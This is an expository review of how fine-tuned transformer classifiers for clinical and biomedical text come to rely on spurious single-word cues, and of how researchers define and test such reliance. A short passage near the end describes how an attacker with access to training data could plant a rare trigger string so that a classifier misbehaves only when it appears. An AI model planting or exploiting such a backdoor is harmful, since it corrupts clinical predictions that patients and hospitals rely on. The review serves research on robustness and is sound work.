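# Single-word cues as a source of spurious classification in pretrained transformers: the evidence from clinical and biomedical text

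## Pretrained transformers, labels and single-word cues

Text classification assigns a piece of writing one or more labels from a fixed list. The labels might indicate whether a progress note records a fall, or which hallmarks of cancer a research abstract discusses. Hospitals and researchers use classification to turn free text into something they can search and count. A common tool is a pretrained transformer, a neural network that learns first from a large body of unlabelled text and then from a much smaller set of texts that people have labelled.

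Such a classifier can assign the correct label for a poor reason. If a word appears mostly in training texts with one label, the classifier may learn to rely on that word, whether or not it is relevant to the label. A lexical cue is a word or short phrase whose presence shifts a classifier's prediction. A spurious cue is a lexical cue that is associated with a label in the training data but has no bearing on whether that label is correct for a given text, though formal definitions of spuriousness differ.

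### From text to label

A transformer works on tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of whole words and word fragments. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) describes a common way to build the vocabulary, in which a program starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent fragment it can make by joining two existing ones, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. That size is about 30,000 for BERT, the 2018 model on which most of this literature builds. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones are split into fragments. BERT's vocabulary comes from general text, so "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, becomes "na", "lo", "xon" and "e", and "acetyltransferase" is split into seven pieces. A single-word cue may therefore be several tokens, which complicates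 any method that scores tokens one at a time.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the new vector for a token is a weighted sum of all the vectors from the layer below, followed by some further arithmetic. Roussinov, Conkie and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text*, write a simplified version as

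v′ᵢ = tanh(W · Σₜ αₜvₜ)

Here vₜ is the vector at position t, and W is a table of numbers learned in training. The weights αₜ add up to 1, and each depends on the pair of vectors at positions i and t. This weighting, called attention, lets the vector for "cold" differ between "cold extremities" and "common cold". For classification, the program puts an extra marker token in front of the text. A final layer converts the marker's top vector into one score per label, and the program picks the label with the highest score.

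With this arithmetic, the final scores can depend on the whole text or almost entirely on one token. The weights, learned in two stages of training, determine how much of the text affects the scores.

The first is pretraining. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Nobody has to label this text, because the original words are the correct answers. A network that fills in the blanks well has learned a good deal about grammar and about which words tend to occur together.

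The second stage, fine-tuning, adds a small output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples. With two labels and vectors of length 768, the new layer has 1,536 weights, compared with the 110 million already in the smaller BERT. Because it adds so few weights, fine-tuning is quick, and Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results takes an hour or less on a single specialised Google processor. Labelled texts are often scarce, however. Among the datasets that Gu and colleagues assembled, one for classifying cancer abstracts has 1,295 training examples and one for answering research questions has 450. In a few hundred texts, a chance association between a word and a label can fit the training data as well as a real rule would.

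### What biomedical and clinical pretraining adds

BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and novels, which prepared it poorly for clinical text such as discharge summaries. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, therefore created ClinicalBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. In one of their tests, MedNLI, models judge whether one clinical statement follows from another. BERT got 77.6% right and ClinicalBERT 80.8%. A version that started from BioBERT, a BERT with extra pretraining on biomedical papers, reached 82.7%.

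Gu and colleagues dropped general text altogether. They trained PubMedBERT from scratch on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, and built its vocabulary from the same abstracts, so "naloxone" and "acetyltransferase" are single tokens. On a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets, PubMedBERT scored 81.16 on average, against 76.11 for BERT. ClinicalBERT scored only 77.29, so pretraining on hospital notes helps little when the task is about research abstracts.

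When Alsentzer and colleagues tested ClinicalBERT on finding names and other identifying details in notes, it did slightly worse than plain BERT. They blame the placeholders that replace patients' names in MIMIC-III, its pretraining text. MIMIC-III also comes from a single hospital, a limitation that Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, tried to remove by pretraining on 20 clinical datasets from several countries. Their model accepts 8,192 tokens at once, enough for the average MIMIC-III discharge summary of about 2,000 tokens, whereas ClinicalBERT's limit is 512.

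All of this improves how the network represents medical language, but it does not determine how the network uses those representations when it is trained on labelled examples. Gu and colleagues themselves warn that a model fine-tuned to detect relations between, say, two drugs may simply memorise which pairs of names go with a relation.

### Encoder classifiers and prompted generative models

BERT and its descendants are encoders: each token's vector can draw on the words to its left and right. GPT-type models are decoders, which use only the words to the left and so can write text one token at a time. Here, an encoder classifier is a BERT-type model fine-tuned to output a label. With a generative model, one can instead write an instruction (a prompt), perhaps with a few worked examples, and ask for the label in words, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Few-Shot Large Language Models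 for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) used both approaches on one task, fine-tuning BioBERT to sort patients' questions into four triage categories and prompting six generative models with no examples, four, or twelve.

Fine-tuning fits a hundred million weights to one labelled dataset, including any spurious cues in it. A prompted model is not fine-tuned, so it cannot learn the dataset's cues this way, though it may have word associations from pretraining or pick some up from the examples in the prompt. Generative models are also commonly fine-tuned, which exposes them to the same risk as encoders.

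Studies that compare the two approaches report a few standard measures. Precision is the share of the texts a classifier marks as positive that are truly positive. Recall is the share of the truly positive texts that it marks as positive. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

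People who need to assign fixed labels to large amounts of text still use encoders. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, reviewed 65 studies published up to the third quarter of 2024, of which 35 relied on fine-tuning and 17 on prompting. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four general tasks, faster and at lower cost. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, classified snippets of obstetric notes as stigmatising, privileging or neutral. A clinical encoder with 345 million parameters reached an F1 of 0.96, higher than generative models many times its size.

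The advantage seems to come more from fine-tuning than from using an encoder. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, tested models on a related task, picking out medical terms in Japanese case reports. Without fine-tuning, the best generative model scored an F1 of 0.337 under lenient matching, against about 0.84 for BERT. After fine-tuning, and with a long enough output limit, all eight generative models of 13 billion parameters or more overtook BERT, scoring 0.882 to 0.914. Stronger prompted models have appeared since most of these tests, so the gap may well have narrowed. Still, a hospital that has labelled notes and wants to process them cheaply on its own machines has good reason to fine-tune.

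### Why a low average error can favour a one-word rule

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the training examples. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that the average over a pooled dataset does not separate features that bear on the label from features that merely accompany it, so any feature that predicts the label helps reduce the error.

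An invented example shows how much a single-word cue can improve a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 social-history notes, the part of a record that covers work, home and habits, and wants to label the 300 that describe drug users. The word "smokes" occurs in 240 of those 300 notes and in 140 of the other 700. A rule that labels every note containing "smokes" as drug use would be right about 240 users and 560 non-users, or 80% of the notes, while always answering "no" would be right about 70%. At a second hospital with the same share of drug users, but where "smokes" occurs in 40% of the notes in both groups, the rule would be right about only 54%.

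| Invented example | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Drug users' notes with "smokes" | 240 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Other notes with "smokes" | 140 of 700 | 280 of 700 |
| Accuracy of the one-word rule | 80% | 54% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 70% | 70% |
| Precision of the rule | 63% | 30% |
| Recall of the rule | 80% | 40% |
| F1 of the rule | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| AUROC of the rule | 0.80 | 0.50 |

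At the second hospital, the rule does worse than a baseline that ignores the notes, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. These figures are hypothetical, but researchers have found a link between smoking and drug-use predictions in models trained on real notes.

Fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, a finer measure than the number of mistakes. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that ignores the text does best at the first hospital by giving every note a 30% chance of drug use, for a cross-entropy of 0.61. A model that checks only for "smokes" can give 63% to the notes with the word and just under 10% to the rest, which lowers cross-entropy by about a quarter, to 0.45. At the second hospital the same probabilities yield 0.80, which is worse than the original 0.61.

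A network with millions of weights need not rely on "smokes" alone when the note also contains "injects heroin". But the direct evidence comes in many phrasings, some negated and most rare, while "smokes" is a single word that appears in 380 notes. As long as the training notes leave the classification of some patients uncertain, the cue still lowers the average error, and the best-scoring solution uses both the cue and the direct evidence.

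The order in which a network learns features may also matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small artificial case. Each input is a string of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so a network must combine them to apply the rule. The third entry alone matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The network learns to use the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the large majority of examples correctly and by a wide margin, little error remains to drive further learning, and the real rule stays suppressed. When the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third entry matches the label and 0% on the rest.

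That network has two layers and is not a transformer. The proof also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, when the share is fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule without forgetting the spurious one.

Grunenwald and colleagues ran an experiment closer to practice, building artificial shortcuts into book reviews, news articles and film plots. They used a small relative of BERT, froze all its pretrained weights and trained only the output layer. On texts like those in the training set, a model trained to discard the shortcuts scored 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points lower than one trained in the ordinary way.

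The loss becomes a gain only when the texts change. A distribution shift is a difference between the texts a model is trained on and the texts it is used on, and the move from the first invented hospital to the second is a simple example. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) connects the risk from spurious correlations to this kind of shift, in which some features keep their relation to the label and others do not. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the name "shortcut" to a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. A model that takes the word "smokes" as a sign of drug use is relying on a single-word shortcut.

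The cause of a drop in performance is harder to isolate in real shifts. The obstetric classifier of Landi and colleagues had an F1 of 0.96, but this fell below 0.70 on notes from another hospital and other specialties. They attribute the drop to words that carry a different tone in different specialties, which suggests that the model relied on cues that no longer held. But they had gathered the snippets by searching for 55 keywords, 13 of which never appeared in the obstetric notes, so the model may also have failed on words it had no chance to learn.

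### The question in three parts

"The model relies on spurious words" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The first is that the association is in the data. Counting the notes that contain "smokes" is enough to establish this without a model, since the word appears in 80% of one group's notes and 20% of the other's.

The next claim is that a trained model uses the association. Two models trained on the same notes can differ in this, because one has learned to use the real evidence and the other has not. Testing the claim requires an intervention, such as deleting "smokes" from a note and checking whether the prediction changes.

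The last claim, that this use causes errors, can be false even when the other two are true. A model may give "smokes" some weight and still classify nearly every note correctly, because "denies drug use" outweighs it or because the association is just as strong at the next hospital. Errors at a new hospital, as in the obstetric case, do not by themselves show that a cue caused them.

How far the behaviour goes depends on whether the reliance on single words is sparse and whether it is general. Reliance is sparse if a prediction depends on a few words and hardly at all on the rest of the text. The label then stays the same when only those words are kept, and flips when only those words are changed. This is a stronger claim than that words matter individually. Roussinov and colleagues used discharge summaries to predict death within 30 days, and a model that only counted words, ignoring their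 order, reached an AUROC of 0.845, against 0.876 for a classifier built on ClinicalBERT. Single words evidently carry most of the usable signal in that task. But the counting model was not sparse, since it could use every word that occurred in at least ten documents, and its score can't be used to tell which words the transformer relied on. Sparse reliance is also not always a fault, because a phrase like "injects heroin" would be enough for a human reader to decide on the label too.

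The behaviour would have to appear in most predictions of ordinary classifiers to count as general. It would also have to appear across different models, tasks and sources of text, and not only in datasets chosen because researchers expected problems. One word that flips some predictions in one dataset is far from enough to show this, though it may matter a great deal to the hospital that supplied the notes.

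## When a word's link to a label counts as spurious

Counting is enough to show that "smokes" is linked to drug use in the invented hospital's notes. It is harder to decide whether that link is spurious, because researchers use "spurious" in conflicting ways.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when two variables move together by coincidence or because an outside variable influences both, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from the same definition. Machine-learning researchers seldom keep to it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. Far more common were the objections that a correlation fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53), and some papers gave several of these reasons.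 These criteria mostly lead to the same conclusion about "smokes", but to different conclusions about a phrase like "palliative care" in a model that predicts death.

### The argument that every single-word link is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the broadest answer in *Competency Problems*. They assume that a text's meaning comes from many pieces in combination, and that context can reverse what any one piece contributes. For example, "amazing" usually praises a film, but a reviewer can also write "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically.

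They infer that no single word should predict the label. In a task that truly tests understanding, which they call a competency problem, each label would be equally common among the texts that contain any given word. With two labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5, where y is the label and xᵢ is the presence of word i.

Real film reviews break this rule because "amazing" appears mostly in positive ones. Gardner and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how often people choose certain words, and argue that a model that exploits it has learned nothing about how words combine into meaning. They conclude that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, however sensible it looks.

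They also model how people introduce such correlations when they build a dataset. Imagine someone who draws texts from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a text contains word i and has label 0, this person discards it with probability r and draws again. All the texts with the word and label 1 survive, but only a share 1 − r of those with the word and label 0, so

p(y = 1 | xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

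With r = 0.5, the share of label 1 among texts with the word rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way does not lower that share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues do not believe that people work like this, but they think the result resembles what human bias does to datasets.

### The z-statistic

To detect an imbalance, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

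z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those texts that have the label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word carried no information. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. For "smokes" and drug use, n is 380, p̂ is 240/380 and p₀ is 0.30, so

z = (0.632 − 0.30) / √(0.30 × 0.70 / 380) = 0.332 / 0.0235 ≈ 14.1

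The observed share is 14 standard errors above the base rate. Among thousands of words, a few will look unusual by chance, so the test needs a strict threshold. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words they tested, which gives a threshold of about z = 5.

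The calculation for "smokes" uses a different p₀ from theirs. They set p₀ to an equal share for each label, which is 0.5 with two labels and ⅓ for SNLI. In the invented hospital, where 70% of patients do not use drugs, a word that occurred in 380 notes and had nothing to do with drugs would still appear in non-users' notes about 70% of the time. With p₀ at 0.5, that word would have a z of 7.8 and be wrongly flagged. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that one can instead require the word to be independent of the label, so that it leaves the label's odds unchanged, and the rest of the argument still works.

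A high z is strong evidence that a word and a label are associated, but the association itself may be weak. If "smokes" occurred in only 19 notes, 12 of them about drug users, the share would still be 63%, but z would be 3.2, below the threshold. For a word that occurred in 38,000 notes, a share of 31.2% would be enough to cross it. Very common words can therefore have the highest z. In SNLI, the top two for the neutral label are "for" and "to". The test describes the dataset, not a model.

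### Objections to the argument

Context can reverse what a word indicates, but the even split requires it to do so half the time, and Eisenstein shows how odd such a language would be. Consider sentences made up of a dish, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose 90% of the positive sentences pair a plain verb with a word of praise, and the other 10% negate a criticism ("wasn't disappointing"). For words like "delicious" to carry no information about the label, they must be just as common in the negative sentences, so 90% of those would have to negate praise, as in "the pizza wasn't delicious". Even then, "wasn't" would predict the label. Both words are uninformative only if exactly half the sentences of each kind contain a negation.

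A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that a language would almost never meet them all. Ordinary usage can therefore produce an imbalance even without biased annotators.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) accepts the premise that context can reverse a word's meaning, and argues that it can also reverse the meaning of a pair of words. Its toy training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good". One could balance the pairs, then the triples and so on, but a dataset that balances every combination up to the length of its longest document leaves a model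 nothing to learn. Gardner and colleagues concede that their choice of words as the unit is somewhat arbitrary.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend the default assumptions that balancing a dataset would remove. People assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless they learn otherwise, and readers need such assumptions because texts leave so much unsaid. Clinical notes are often terse, and a reader who finds only "naloxone given, good response" will reasonably suspect an opioid overdose. A model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn to make that inference.

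Whether a word's link to a label is a fault also depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues say that "amazing" is a useful feature for someone who wants accurate labels, and misleading only for someone who wants to test whether a machine understands language. A hospital that sorts notes wants accurate labels. It can use the z-statistic to find words to examine more closely, but a high value is no reason to call a word spurious.

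### What happens to the label when the word changes

Another approach is to imagine an edit. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment alone, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this intuition into a definition. Let Z be something that an analyst thinks should not matter, such as the type of food, and let X(z) be the text as it would have read if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

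f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A predictor that fails this condition gives different answers to texts that differ only in something irrelevant.

Eisenstein uses the restaurant sentences to show that counting words and editing them can give conflicting results in both directions. If diners like pizza better than sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although swapping the dishes never changes the sentiment. If half of all sentences contained a negation, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" would predict the label, yet changing either one would reverse it. The z-statistic would flag "pizza" and miss the other two.

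Eisenstein recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them would not affect it. A program can find words that predict the label, but someone who knows the task has to judge whether changing those words would affect the label.

### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation words show why "the label depends on this word" can be true while "this word settles the label" is false. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two with a pair of probabilities borrowed from the theory of causation. Writing Y(·) for the label that a text would have after an edit, and averaging over contexts, they define

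PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a text with both the word and the label, replacing the word with another that fits would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a text with neither, adding the word would produce the label.

The title "Titanic" in a film review scores close to zero on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" can be necessary for a label. For example, the claim "The differential will not grow" contradicts the sentence "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but removing "not" removes the contradiction. The word is still far from sufficient, because plenty of sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing, so a competent reader uses it together with the words around it.

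Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency. This would make "not" about as spurious as "Titanic". They admit that a strict reading makes almost every word spurious, since context can nearly always change how a word bears on the label. Their distinction by necessity is more useful for deciding how a model should treat a word. A model should ignore "Titanic", but it will make mistakes if it ignores "not" or treats it as enough by itself to determine the label. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, similarly considers a spurious feature harmful when it alone is enough to trigger a prediction.

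An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports the distinction. They added an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks, to a dataset of sentence pairs. Erasing the information about this cue from a trained model's internal representation barely changed its accuracy. But accuracy dropped sharply on the hardest group of examples when they erased information about how many words the two sentences share, which matters for judging whether one follows from the other.

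A word's link to a label can also be partly legitimate and partly spurious. Negation often creates a real contradiction, but people paid to write contradictory sentences also use "not" more than other writers do. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the correlation between negation and contradiction in such datasets is absent from text written under more natural conditions. A model trained on these datasets could learn to treat "not" as evidence of contradiction, which is legitimate, but give it too much weight.

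Sentiment words are an even harder case. On the competency argument, "amazing" is spurious. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, however, Wang and Culotta (2020) treat such words as the causes of the label, and create new training examples by swapping them for antonyms and reversing the label. Adding "amazing" to a neutral review will often make it positive, so the word's sufficiency is fairly high. Its necessity depends on the length of the review, because a long rave review stays positive without it.

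Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, regard sentiment words as the surface form of the label itself, and in their test they found none that BERT used as a shortcut. By contrast, they call negation in sentence pairs logically independent of the right answer, though Joshi and colleagues call it necessary. The two views are compatible because "not" can occur with any label across a dataset, while removing it from a particular pair can change the answer.

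Most people would still say that "delicious" is proper evidence of sentiment and "wasn't" is suspect. Eisenstein observes that neither counting words nor editing them justifies this preference, since both words can predict the label and changing either can reverse it. He tentatively suggests looking across many tasks and preferring that each word inform only a few labels. "Wasn't" would fail this test because it appears across many tasks, while "delicious" would pass.

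### Five words from medicine and biology

The definitions are easier to compare on cases. The judgements in this table are thought experiments, not measurements.

| Word and question | Would removing it change the right label? | Would adding it produce the label? | Where a one-word rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "randomized": does the abstract report a randomised trial? | Sometimes, unless "randomly assigned" remains | Usually | "Randomized trials are needed" |
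| "mice": is the evidence preclinical? | Sometimes, unless other animal work remains | Often | A trial in humans that cites earlier work in mice |
| "denies": is chest pain absent? | Often | Rarely | "Chest pain since morning, denies fever" |
| "woman": does the note document hypertension? | No | No | A clinic where the link between sex and hypertension differs |
| "palliative care": will the patient die within 30 days? | No | No | A hospital that refers patients early |

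All five words could have a high z in a suitable dataset, so counting would not distinguish them. "Randomized" and "mice" are good keywords because their meanings are close to that of the category, but this depends on the question the classifier has to answer. If it had to decide which hallmarks of cancer an abstract discusses, "mice" would describe the researchers' methods rather than their findings. The word would then become a spurious cue if researchers happened to study one hallmark mostly in mice.

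In clinical notes, "denies" negates the symptom that follows it. A classifier needs the word to avoid reading "denies chest pain" as a report of chest pain, but if it relied on the word alone, it would miss the chest pain of a patient who has it and denies a fever.

"Woman" is the clearest spurious cue of the five. A note about a "58-year-old woman with hypertension" would document hypertension just as well if the patient were a man, so changing the patient's sex should not change the prediction. If the task were to predict who will develop hypertension in the next ten years, the patient's sex might be a legitimate predictor. Veitch and colleagues accept that whether an association is spurious depends on the model's use, and they leave that judgment to the analyst.

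"Palliative care" is the hardest case. Deleting the phrase from a note does not affect whether the patient survives, so it is irrelevant by the editing test. But the same is true of "metastatic" and every other word in the note, and a definition that rules out all the evidence is useless for prediction. The test runs into this problem because of the direction of causation. The text determines the label when an annotator assigns it by reading the note, but when the label is a later death, as in the task that Roussinov and colleagues studied, the illness shapes both the text and the outcome.

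Veitch and colleagues' definition can handle this, because Z need not be a word. If Z is the hospital's referral policy, the prediction must be the same for the actual note and for the note as it would have read under a different policy.

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* by asking whether the link between a feature and the outcome in training still holds when the model is used. Their example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Cloudy areas in the lungs indicate the disease at any hospital, but a hospital's watermark is informative only among the training hospitals, some of which treat more COVID-19 patients than others. By this standard, "palliative care" is a sound predictor within one hospital whose practice is stable, but a shortcut if the model is used at a hospital that refers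 patients much earlier.

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a stricter rule, proposed by Piccininni in 2020, under which only causes of the outcome can be used as predictors, not its consequences. "Palliative care" would probably fail this rule, since a referral mostly reflects the doctors' expectation that the patient will die. A model that relies on the phrase may therefore be accurate without giving the doctors any new information.

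### Keywords, confounders, memorised notes and planted triggers

A spurious cue corresponds to what Joshi and colleagues call an irrelevant feature. "Smokes" is one when the label is whether a note documents the patient's drug use. "Injects heroin" is a legitimate keyword for that label, even though it will mislead a classifier that ignores context when the note says that the patient's brother injects heroin. Accuracy does not distinguish spurious cues from legitimate ones, because "smokes" could easily be the better predictor at a hospital where the notes describe most heroin injection in vaguer terms.

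A confounder is a variable that influences both the word and the label, and it need not appear in the text. Poverty might raise the rates of both smoking and drug use among a hospital's patients. The word "smokes" is then only one sign of poverty in the text, and deleting it leaves others, such as "tobacco" and "two packs a day". *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for whole concepts. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a model may label a complaint about a "Thai steak" as positive, even if those words never appeared in training, because its vectors for food words lie close together.

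The choice of texts can also create an association, even without a confounder. Suppose a hospital sends its annotators only notes that record smoking or drug use. Every note that doesn't record smoking must then record drug use, so "smokes" becomes evidence against drug use. Veitch and colleagues call this selection. It can reverse a correlation that holds among all the patients.

Memorisation is a different failure from relying on a spurious cue. A large network can recall an individual training note by some rare detail, such as an unusual drug name, and attach that note's label to the detail. A word that occurs only in one drug user's note has a z of only 1.5, so the test for artifacts will not find it. Memorised details help on the training notes but hardly at all on new ones, even from the same hospital. A spurious cue would still work on those new notes, so the usual test on held-back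 notes from the same source will expose memorisation but can miss a spurious cue completely.

Researchers sometimes add a cue on purpose, so that they know in advance which cue a model might learn. Joshi and colleagues added exclamation marks to 25% of the examples, and 90% of those had the neutral label. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, stamped chest X-rays with symbols that usually matched the diagnosis. They trained an ordinary image network on these X-rays, then trained it further on a small set of clean images. Its average AUROC was 0.992 when the symbols marked the patients with each diagnosis and 0.012 when they marked the patients without it. An AUROC of 0.012 means that, in almost every pair of one patient with the diagnosis and one without, the network gave the higher score to the patient without it.

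An attacker with access to the training data could plant a cue in the same way and keep it secret. They would do best to choose a string that almost never occurs in real notes, so that the classifier behaves normally until they insert it. "Smokes" can become a cue without anyone planting it, and it can cause a misclassification whenever it appears in an ordinary social history.

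## How to test whether a classifier depends on a word

In ordinary notes, where nobody has deliberately inserted a cue, researchers first have to find suspicious words and then check whether a trained classifier uses them. Some tests need only a table of word counts, while others change the classifier's input and record the effect on its output. The count-based tests are useful for listing candidate words, but people often treat them as proof that the classifier depends on those words.

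### Association statistics

The odds ratio compares the odds of a label in texts that contain a word with the odds in texts that do not. At the first invented hospital, the notes with "smokes" cover 240 drug users and 140 other patients, and the notes without it cover 60 and 560. The odds ratio is therefore

(240 / 140) / (60 / 560) = 16

A word unrelated to the label has an odds ratio of about 1. Unlike the z-statistic, the ratio does not rise just because the dataset is larger.

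Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

For "smokes" and drug use, this is ln(0.24 / (0.38 × 0.30)), or 0.74, where zero would mean no association. A word that occurs in only 19 notes, 12 about drug users and 7 about other patients, gets the same score, so rare words can rank highest by chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reduced this risk by adding 100 to the raw counts, which turns 12 and 7 into 112 and 107. The words they linked to contradiction in SNLI include "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat". They attributed the link for "cat" to the many dogs in the photographs used to build the dataset.

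Like the z-statistic, both measures describe the notes and not the classifier.

### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a classifier given only part of the input, which should not be enough to find the answer. SNLI suits this test because each example has two parts, a premise that annotators read and a hypothesis they wrote to fit one of three labels. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a similar dataset drawn from many kinds of writing, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

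Such a baseline can use combinations of clues that a word count misses. But a high score shows only that the hypotheses contain clues to the label. A classifier that reads both sentences may not rely on those clues, because it may have learned to use the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use the context by editing it by hand. They took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and changed the context so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis has a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the edited premise puts her in the Sahara. On 600 such edits, a RoBERTa model (a BERT variant with more pretraining) given both the premise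 and the hypothesis was right at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the hypothesis follows from the premise.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of test. It replaces each premise with a random one from another example, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counts how often a model drops its earlier, non-neutral prediction. Fine-tuned models did so at least 97% of the time on RTE, a smaller dataset of sentence pairs, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, models given only part of the input score far above chance, yet models given the full input still changed their answers at least 97% of the time when part of it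 was replaced. A high partial-input score is therefore a poor guide to whether the full model ignores the rest of the input.

The swap has its own limitation. A model that merely counts shared words would pass, because two random sentences share few words.

MedNLI's clinical statements also come in pairs, so they allow the same tests. A progress note is less clearly divided, but one could train a classifier on a single section, such as the social history, and see how well it predicts a diagnosis recorded elsewhere.

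### Attention and saliency maps

Attention weights may not show which words a transformer used, although many people have read them that way. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often do not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that the weights are a noisy indicator of importance. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that the prediction often stayed the same when Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero.

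One likely reason is that every layer mixes the vectors, so a large weight on the position of "smokes" in an upper layer may not be a large weight on the word itself.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against using attention as an explanation contains errors, and that a part of the weights that plays a causal role can be isolated. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, accept that simple averages of attention weights are unreliable, but they learned a weighting of the individual attention components that works about as well as repeatedly deleting words. They learned this weighting from deletions, so the evidence that the method works still comes from changing the input.

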